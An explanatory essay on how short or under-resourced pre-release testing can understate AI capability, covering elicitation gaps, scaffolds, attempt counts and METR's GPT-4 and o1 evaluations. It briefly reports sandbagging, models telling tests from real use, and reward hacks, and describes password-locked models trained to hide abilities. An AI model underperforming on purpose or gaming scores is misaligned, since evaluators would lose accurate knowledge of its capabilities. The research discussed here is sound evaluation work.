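# How short and under-resourced testing before release understates what AI models can do

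## What a capability test before release measures, and how it can fall short

Pre-deployment assessment means testing an AI model's capabilities before its developer releases it to the public. Testers look above all for abilities that could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, lists knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, skill at psychological manipulation, and the ability to do AI research or act autonomously.

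Developers run many of these tests themselves. Some also bring in outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 2026, UK AISI tested a restricted preview of an Anthropic model and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no earlier model had done (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access and sometimes for permission to publish. METR's staff had a high level of access inside Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

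When deciding how to release a model, developers compare its test results with capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A company might set one at the point where a model could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. If the tests put the model below that point, the company can release it with ordinary protections. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, state the premise behind this reasoning, which is that a model that does not show a capability under test probably cannot do harm with it. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how the testers ran the test.

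### How a test of an AI agent runs

Many of these tests evaluate AI agents. An agent works through a task in many steps, uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, and chooses each step based on the results of the last. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so somebody has to write a program, called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to a computer, feeds back the results and keeps track of the task.

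METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such test. Staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves, which for an unreleased model includes setting up access controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface. They try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and correct easily fixed problems that cause spurious failures, such as a bug or a badly formatted prompt. They then run the model six independent times on each task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in total. A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches either its time limit or its token budget, which limits how many tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes) it can use in that run.

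METR chooses tasks with clear success criteria, so a program can score most of the results. Staff then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Software and people both flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which scores to change. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

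METR reports the outcome as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To get it, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, averages their successful times, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against human time. With t for the human time and h for the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

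p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. A time horizon is easy to misread. METR (2026) published a note in January in which one of the measure's main authors warned that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor are equal multiples equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

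### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. METR's staff do this when they choose a scaffold and repair spurious failures. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it access to tools, generating several answers and keeping the best, using scaffolds that guide it through rounds of revision, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Testers may also train the model further on similar tasks. UK AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

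Some symbols help here. Call everything that a tester can vary a set-up, e: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, even the version of the model. Let S(e) be the score that the model would average under that set-up. The testers search a set of set-ups, E_test, and report the best score they find:

C_test = the maximum of S(e) over E_test

After release, users search a set of their own, E_use, and the best score there is C_use. The elicitation gap is the difference:

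G = C_use − C_test

Under-elicitation means that a test understates a model's capability because the testers did too little to find what the model can do. It is most harmful when a capability threshold T lies above the capability measured in the test (C_test) but not above the capability the model shows in use (C_use), so that C_test < T ≤ C_use. The developer then releases the model as safe, even though it has reached a threshold in the developer's own rules. If both values are well below the threshold, a gap of the same size doesn't change the decision.

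If users can reproduce every set-up the testers tried, then E_use includes all of E_test. The best score in E_use is therefore at least as high as the best in E_test, so G cannot be negative. Suppose, with made-up figures, that testers try two scaffolds, which score 30% and 45%. Users have both, and six months later someone writes a third that scores 60%. The gap is then 15 points. If nobody ever writes a scaffold that scores above 45%, the gap is zero.

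Sometimes, though, testers have a version of the model that users never get. Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure on a test, so a developer may give evaluators a version without the refusals. If that version scores 70% on the same tasks and the public never gets past 60%, G is −10 points, and the test has overstated what the public can do. Barnett and Thiergart see this as possibly reassuring, because evaluators who are better equipped than any attacker can more plausibly claim to have found whatever an attacker would find. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers get the unrestricted version, for example because the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or somebody steals them.

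Testers can also only estimate S(e) from a limited number of runs. If they try many set-ups on the same tasks and report the highest result, they tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance, and the reported score can exceed the true one even when E_test lies within E_use. That is why testers choose the set-up on a separate development set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, suggests exploring with two to five items first, then tuning on roughly 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% untouched for the final score. The Network counts tuning on the reported items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

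How far E_use extends is a matter of judgement, because an amateur will try less than an intelligence service and everybody's set-ups improve with time. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to match its elicitation to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The raters gave that commitment 75%, and wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers to have and how much computing power it would spend on extra training. METR's guidelines from March 2024 similarly aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training on text, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and act as an agent. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not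 by then carried out a full evaluation using that method.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

For the purpose of a threshold, a model has a capability if at least one set-up in E_use reaches it. One genuine success is enough to show this, but a failure rules out only the set-up that failed. To show that the capability is absent, a tester would have to rule out all the others too. A test therefore sets a lower bound on capability but does not, by itself, set an upper one, a point that *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls "by now a commonplace of AI evaluation". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the same distinction in philosophical terms, between competence and performance. In these terms, a system is capable of something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and a failed performance does not show that the competence is missing.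 According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about what a model can do is only a statement about a test configuration if it gives no account of the elicitation behind it.

Even a success needs careful interpretation, because it reflects the whole set-up and not only the model. Riegler and colleagues put a very small model into a pipeline with hand-built tools for finding software flaws, and the pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. With the hand-built parts switched off, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for two. The first result is a fair lower bound on what the pipeline can do with that program, but poor evidence about the model. Scoring can also count failures as successes. In another experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of attempts to make it produce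 harmful material. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had counted as successful and found nothing that a person could act on.

Barnett and Thiergart say that more testing cannot turn the lower bound on a model's capability into an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best that the model can do. Taken strictly, that seems right, but a release decision can rest on a weaker claim. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR concedes in a footnote that a second team trying 100 strategies might still find one that brings a large gain within a week, and it does not ask evaluators to rule that out. It also asks them to state that any safety margin, the allowance added to a result for capability that further effort might bring out,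 is large enough.

The weaker standard is better suited to the danger of misuse, where only what human users can get the model to do matters. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle outdo those users, though they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss something. The standard is less suited to the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes, because the model might use abilities that no human tester ever found. Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

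### Why the number of attempts matters

Chance plays a part even when the set-up stays fixed, because the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while a user who makes 100 has about an 87% chance. In UK AISI's test of the Anthropic preview, the model completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% was the true rate, a tester with a single attempt would have missed the ability 70% of the time, and one with three attempts about a third of the time.

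The same formula shows that a short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence, because at that rate a tester would see ten straight failures one time in twenty. With six attempts, the number METR uses per task, the upper limit is about 39%. A tester would need 149 straight failures to lower the limit to 2%. These limits apply only to the set-up tested, and the model's success rate could be far higher with a different scaffold.

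METR's time horizon depends much less on any one task because it pools results from more than a hundred, but pooling hides how much an agent's success rate varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help with the mixed tasks. For the tasks it always failed, a handful of runs cannot show whether the agent is unable to do them or would succeed only rarely.

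How much a rare success should count depends on how the model is used. A person who can easily check answers needs only one correct answer, so the natural score is pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a failed attempt would have serious consequences or expose the user, the average success rate is a better guide. The same model can score very differently on the two measures.

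### What testers run short of

Seven constraints can keep E_test small or make its scores unreliable: calendar time, staff effort, scaffold quality, token budget, number of attempts, access to the final model, and the difficulty range of the tasks. They often occur together but need different remedies.

The most obvious limit is calendar time. If METR's routine takes one to two weeks when it goes well, an evaluator with a few days has to drop something, and the slow parts are the repairs and the human review. Staff effort is a separate limit, because a longer window does not help a team with nobody free to use it. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should read every test run that fell short of the best score, record why, and sort the failures by how easily further work could fix them. METR does not promise to cover every notable release, citing limited capacity, and as of its May 2026 update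 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects third-party evaluators to be short of resources often, but leaves open which parts of its advice they should put first. Evaluators also have little settled practice to follow. Consistent ways of running evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency that closed in March 2026.

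The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison from a project called AgentFlow, in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a benchmark's 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it used. An evaluator who used the worst of these scaffolds would have reported a quarter of the pass rate the model could already reach with the best one.

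A small token budget cuts off runs that were still making progress, and in the results these look the same as runs that would never have succeeded. For this reason, some evaluators now plot a capability curve, which shows how the score changes with the token budget, instead of reporting a single score. A larger budget and more attempts both cost money, but they aren't interchangeable, since ten short attempts will not finish a task that needs one long one.

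An evaluator may be unable to test the final model at its full capability. The evaluator may get a checkpoint, a version saved before training finished, and the released model may be stronger. Or the evaluator may get a version that still refuses some requests. The Network also warns that a provider can unintentionally serve a degraded model, for instance by misconfiguring the prompt format or rounding the weights more coarsely, and that total scores may not reveal the problem. It advises comparing early results with the developer's figures and investigating any large discrepancy.

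The last constraint is the tasks themselves. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, testers cannot tell how much more it could do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizons in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Such measurements can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it. A percentage score cannot rise above 100%, but a time horizon comes from a fitted curve, and when the model fails few tasks, the estimate depends more on the statistician's choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In November METR published an update with more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite,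 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Two other problems can distort a score however much time and money the testers have. One is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. This is a live concern because some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. The other is contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions or answers and can therefore score higher than it would on unfamiliar tasks.

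## GPT-4, 2023 to 2024: how much further effort added

In March 2024 METR published an attempt to measure an elicitation gap. Its staff took OpenAI's GPT-4, by then a year old, and recorded how much its success on a set of tasks rose, first with OpenAI's successive rounds of post-training and then with METR's own improvements to the scaffold. METR wanted the figure because it was recommending that developers add a safety margin to their test results and needed to estimate how large that margin should be.

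### METR's experiment

METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families. Some came from public benchmarks, such as GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Others were small computer tasks, like building a simple web server or copying a game that runs on a web server. Question answering and reasoning counted for about 60% of the final score, cybersecurity for 2% and AI research for 1%. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably have helped these agents little.

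METR first kept the scaffold simple and compared three versions of GPT-4: GPT-4-base, the model before any post-training; the version OpenAI released in March 2023; and the June 2023 update. It left out the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, because a difference in scores might have come from something other than post-training.

METR then kept the June model and changed the scaffold. It used four scaffolds, which roughly retraced its own work over the previous year. The basic one had a short prompt and let the model run commands in Bash and Python. The second used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. The third added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images. In the most elaborate, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model picked one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the June model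 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

In the basic scaffold, GPT-4-base succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June version on 30%. METR gives the increase as 26 percentage points, presumably because it subtracted before rounding. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold brought a comparable gain. METR's own improvements raised the June version's success rate from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of 6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

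METR also ran two open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit. ReAct is a simple pattern in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. Both agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, even though METR had adapted them to its own systems. METR concluded that a tester can easily make an agent worse by accident.

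METR listed several reasons why its figures might be off, two of which would make the gains look too large. First, it picked tasks that it expected to show differences between these particular agents. For some task families, it ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on a few tasks and kept the family only if that agent succeeded at least once. A set with more very easy and very hard tasks would have shown smaller differences. Second, METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for GPT-4-base, so the 5% starting point may be too low.

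Other reasons suggest the opposite, that METR's results understate what further work could add. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered one kind of training. With full access to the weights, it might have achieved much more. It also never fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, which it called an obvious technique. The tasks weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to optimise GPT-4 for dangerous work, which would leave more room for easy gains there. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

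### Whose effort produced the gain

The large gain in this experiment came from OpenAI training its own model. An outside evaluator with a week of access could not have produced it by improving a prompt. Few evaluators would test a raw model and report the result as its capability, so the 26-point difference does not reflect a common mistake. The experiment does suggest that if a developer hands over an early checkpoint, before training it to follow instructions and use tools, the test can miss most of what the finished model will do.

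The 8-point gain from about a year of scaffold development is the relevant figure for an evaluator who receives a nearly finished model. It is a little under a third of the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, if the comparison is fair. METR had doubts about that too, because it had put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents and then applied the same techniques to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort, the older model might have scored higher, which would make the gap smaller and the 8 points a larger share of it.

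In the GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's post-training mattered about as much as one generation of model, and METR's scaffolds mattered a good deal less. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's 2024 work for the stronger claim that elicitation makes a much larger difference to agents than the model version does, but the GPT-4 experiment does not show this.

Whether post-training counts as elicitation is also debatable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more likely to do what it could already do from training that lets it do something new. The training method alone does not show which has happened. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may only strengthen behaviour it already had. METR measured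 success rates, which rise in both cases. The distinction matters if somebody steals a raw model. Thieves might bring out an existing ability with fairly little effort, but they would have to repeat much of OpenAI's training to get an ability that the training created.

The experiment came up again in a discussion of the essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, which argues that companies move on to the next model before they have found out what the current one can do. One commenter pointed out that METR had gained less from its own work than it would have by waiting six months for better post-training. The commenter took this as some evidence that even the best scaffolds available three years later would not have drastically changed METR's results. They were more worried about untapped gains from post-training, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length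 before answering, had shown that such gains existed. That seems fair, since testers can try better scaffolds before a model is released but cannot try a training method that hasn't been invented.

### Sorting failures by how easily they can be fixed

METR's elicitation guidelines, from the same month, describe what an evaluator should do with the time available, starting with basic elicitation. METR asks for at least some fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and for the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and handle tasks too long to fit into its context (the text it can take in at once). If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator should use whichever performs best.

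The evaluator then runs the agent on a development set, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three classes. Suppose three runs on different tasks all score zero.

- In one, the agent submitted its answer without checking it, although it had plenty of tokens left. METR calls this a *spurious* failure. A little fine-tuning would fix it, or a scaffold that tells the agent how many tokens remain and reminds it to check.
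- In another, the agent checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens before finishing. This is a *tradeoff*. Telling the agent to hurry would rescue this task and spoil others that need care.
- In the last, the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR calls this a *real* failure, because it has no obvious fix and further effort might or might not help.

The scores don't distinguish these runs, so someone has to read the transcripts, often more than one. METR treats a habit as spurious if it recurs, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person without specialist knowledge could notice and correct it. The technical error, by contrast, can only be recognised by a reader who understands the concept. Evaluators then try to fix the failures by changing the prompt, the tools or the model's training. They run the tasks again and read the new failures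 to see whether the change helped or the problem just appeared elsewhere.

METR asks evaluators to fix or patch every spurious failure on the development set and to make an honest attempt at fixing real failures. For tradeoffs, evaluators may either patch each case wherever it appears or look for a general fix on the development set. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

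The evaluators run the held-out test set only after this. If a spurious failure appears there, they may fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures, and so do tradeoffs unless the evaluators had already decided to patch them.

Evaluators could abuse the chance to correct a test after seeing the results, and METR tried to limit this. A third party should be able to check from the transcripts that each failure was classified correctly. Evaluators should not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, they may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks. The method still relies on judgement. METR acknowledged that it could overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treated some failures as spurious,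 and that it could underestimate one because some easily removed limits never show up as a particular mistake in a transcript. For example, a technique might improve the model's reasoning a little on every task.

METR hoped that a small team with working systems and some experience could do all this within a month, but still called the work labour-intensive. The procedure was untested, and METR had not confirmed by experiment that its classes of failure were distinct or responded to repairs as expected. Later that year, testers encountered spurious failures in a real assessment of OpenAI's o1-preview.

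### How large a safety margin should be

Repairing failures cannot show what somebody else will achieve in six months' time. METR (2024) dealt with this in an example protocol that allows for the unknown separately. The evaluator measures the model's capability, adjusts the result upwards for whatever further elicitation or training might add before the next test, and compares the adjusted figure with the threshold. With M for the margin, and C_test and T as before, the model stays below the threshold only if

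C_test + M < T

The right M depends on the decision. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them, and one that plans to train a larger version has to allow for the effect of the extra computing power.

METR expressed capability in this protocol as a length of task, though it calculated the figure differently from its later time horizons. It divided tasks into levels, starting with those that take a person one to four minutes, and each level covered tasks four times as long as the one below. An agent's success rates on the levels add up to a total L, and the horizon in hours is

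H = 4^L / 60

An agent with L = 2.5 has a horizon of 32 minutes. If the evaluators believe that more elicitation could add half a level, the adjusted horizon is 64 minutes, because half a level always doubles the horizon on this scale. If the agent had to stay below a hypothetical limit of one hour, this margin would change its result from a pass to a fail, so a margin that looks small can decide the outcome.

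The GPT-4 experiment was METR's best evidence on how large M should be, but its result is hard to use here because it is a percentage of tasks solved on a mixed set, and 8 points on that set do not convert into a definite number of levels. METR suggested using similar experiments to work out how its horizon score grows with elicitation effort. In the meantime it offered only what it called a very conservative bound: a model with a measured horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in the computing power behind it. METR said it had no mapping from scores to precautions that it felt able to defend for longer horizons, and the leading models of 2026 are well past an hour.

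In its protocol, METR aimed for an evaluation that took less than a month and cost less than $2 million, partly because a month seemed a reasonable time to delay a release. If a developer's team could not get much better performance from a model in that time, METR thought this was "moderately good evidence" that others would need a large effort to do so. But general progress on agents might later make that effort unnecessary. More work before release does little to address this, so developers need to leave a safety margin or test the model again.

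OpenAI has since adopted the general idea in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and that it accounts for this uncertainty. The quoted passage does not quantify the allowance.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody knew the most GPT-4 could do. If METR's scaffolds added 8 points, better methods might have added another 8 or another 40. Researchers can get around this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and then testing which methods find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using small open models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained each one to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate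 a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password gave them a known maximum, so they could measure how close each method came to it without the password.

The models were designed to show only their weaker performance on an ordinary prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues had not tried to harden them against cleverer prompts, so they left such prompts out of the comparison, and their results concern only training. On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions brought a model close to its ceiling, and a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, a few examples helped a great deal, but the models never reached the ceiling.

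Poor examples did not work nearly as well. When the researchers used solutions from a weaker model, performance rose above that model's level but then plateaued below the ceiling, however many examples they added. They pointed out that this affects real assessments, because Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude when testing it for weapons-related and cyber abilities. A disappointing result after such training is weaker evidence of what the model can do.

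The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations but needs a way to recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors when the model's visible performance was good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics because the weak model seldom produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

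One gap in METR's experiment is that it did not train GPT-4 on human demonstrations, which was the most effective method for recovering the planted abilities. But planted abilities are probably easier to recover than natural ones, perhaps because Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to be good at the task and then taught them to conceal it. In a toy experiment with very small models, those that had learned to hide the skill from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Fine-tuning also doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or a better scaffold. And good demonstrations may not exist for the abilities that worry people most, if the model is already better than the humans who would write them.

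### Commercial and simple scaffolds in 2026

By 2026 the companies had put far more work into scaffolds than METR had in 2023. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were built for programming and tuned to each company's own models, while METR was mostly still using two general-purpose scaffolds. If the commercial scaffolds performed much better, METR's published time horizons would be too low. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* made this criticism in April 2026. The essay was corrected after a reader pointed out that METR had already compared these scaffolds with its own, and it called the result "really surprising".

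METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compares Claude Code with METR's version of ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR drew many random resamples of its data and recalculated the time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

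The researcher who ran the comparison checked whether it was unfair to the commercial products. Some correct answers had been marked wrong because of stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. Claude Code seemed to be still improving when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens, so the researcher ran it again with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. The comparison may still have been unfair, because METR's adaptation of both products was "still rough around the edges" and a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better in Codex. The researcher doubted that using that version would more than double the time horizon.

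Some of the failures would have counted as spurious under METR's 2024 list. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, although there was no user to respond. Codex and Claude Code are mostly for people who check the work and answer questions, whereas METR's agents work alone. This may be why the companies' work on these products brought so little advantage on METR's tasks. The products and METR's agents might not perform equally well when someone supervises them closely.

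Several other comparisons from 2026 also found small differences between scaffolds. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested agents on 65 tasks that required making software run faster. Averaged over three models, scores in Claude Code and two open-source scaffolds were within about 3 points of one another, and no difference was significant. Changing the model changed scores by up to 12.7 points. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research problems ran into much the same obstacles in Claude Code and Codex as in the researchers' own scaffold, and overall results were similar.

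However, scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points in tasks solved, but by a factor of about 40 in tokens used per solved task. With one of the models, the scaffold that used the most tokens averaged roughly 570,000 per attempt, more than METR allowed GPT-4 in 2024. An evaluator who gives every scaffold the same token budget could therefore stop one before it finishes without limiting another.

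The clearest exception is *ISO-Bench* (2026), another test of making software faster, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both Claude Code and a scaffold called TRAE. On one codebase, Claude Code succeeded on 46.2% of tasks and TRAE on 28.2%. On the other, Claude Code succeeded on 26.7% and TRAE on 80.0%. The second pair of figures is consistent with a set of only 15 tasks, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss. Two scaffolds may have equal averages over a whole suite even though each does much better than the other on part of it. An evaluator with time for only one scaffold would have understated what the model could do on one of the two codebases.

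Scaffolds may also matter less to stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published scores on a software-engineering benchmark. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the problems in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference may come from the model version rather than the scaffold. More complicated scaffolds were not reliably better, and a minimal one with well-chosen commands came close to the full-featured ones.

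These results are consistent with the much wider spread in the AgentFlow comparison, because that comparison runs from the worst public scaffold to the best, while METR and most of the others compared scaffolds that already worked well. METR saw the same pattern in 2024, when two off-the-shelf agents scored below its simplest scaffold and a year of further work added a modest amount at most. On routine programming tasks, a hurried evaluator probably loses more by using a scaffold that is broken or badly suited to the model than by lacking an elaborate one. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex, but METR still reported its results with ReAct.

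## o1-preview and o1, 2024: scores that rose as testers fixed their tools

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which METR had tested before the release. Readers of OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, estimated that METR had access for about ten days.

METR tested the models on two sets of tasks, one for acting autonomously and one for AI research. Neither model exceeded the best public model METR had evaluated. But METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do, because their reasoning and planning looked strong, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

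The gain from the scaffold is probably the most informative of these. If a score is still rising when access ends, the final figure depends on the end date as well as the model. One of METR's researchers later said the improvement took only a few days of human effort. With GPT-4, by contrast, about a year of scaffold development had added 8 points, which METR could not distinguish from chance. METR had built those earlier scaffolds around models that did not reason at length before acting, so there may have been more easy gains to find with a new kind of model.

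Ten days wasn't enough for METR to test the model, even though it already had its tasks and software, because staff also had to find and repair spurious failures. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds of repair a new model will need.

METR also compared o1-preview and other agents with human experts on AI research tasks, and found that every agent outperformed the humans when each side had two hours in total. With eight hours, the humans beat the best agent scores, and they kept improving with more time. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the reference solution they started from. But the agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and occasionally one was very good. On a task that involved speeding up low-level code, both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human solutions. An evaluator who ran only a few attempts would have seen mostly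 failures and might have missed these successes.

### METR's results for o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and its system card again included results from METR. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main finding that o1, with a scaffold tailored to it, performed about as well as people given two hours per attempt at a task.

This "two hours" is not a time horizon in the sense METR later used. It comes from comparing total scores on the same tasks. Let F(t) be the average score that people reach if they must stop after time t. An agent with score S then has a human-time equivalent of t, where

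F(t) = S

As a made-up example, suppose people complete 40% of the tasks within one hour and 50% within two. An agent that improves from 40% to 50% has doubled its human-time equivalent, although its score rose by only a quarter. The size of the jump depends on how many tasks in the set take people between one and two hours. In thezvi's interpretation, o1 went from one hour to two after only minor tuning.

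In December, METR did not regard two hours as a good upper bound either, for much the same reasons as in September. Performance had again risen significantly once staff began tailoring the scaffold. Even afterwards, METR judged about 70% of the failures it observed likely to be spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. For o1-preview, it had said only that the rate was high. o1 had also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve.

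METR also lacked information that more days of testing would not necessarily have provided. It did not know what format OpenAI had trained o1 to use when calling tools, or other details of the training that would have helped it interpret the results. OpenAI could have supplied the format in a short document. Instead, METR's staff had to spend part of their limited access working it out by trial and error.

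The 70% is a share of the failures, so its effect on the score depends on how many runs failed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of runs. If 70% of the remaining runs failed spuriously, those failures make up 42% of all runs. Turning all of them into successes would raise the score to 82%, but the real gain would be smaller because a run may fail for a second reason once the first is fixed. The METR researcher also cautioned that METR's criteria for "spurious" were broad and included many problems that small changes to a scaffold would not solve. In experiments with earlier models, about half of such failures had been fixable with little effort. If half of the spurious failures in this example became successes, the score would still rise by 21 points, to 61%.

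thezvi thought such repairs would be very easy and expected o1 to do much better than two hours before long, plausibly four or more. The METR researcher was more restrained. Better scaffolds had not so far produced groundbreaking advances, but after o1-preview's release, scaffolds such as AIDE had substantially improved its coding, and the researcher expected comparable gains for o1. This is some evidence that the September result had been too low, at least for coding, and that outsiders made up part of the difference within about three months.

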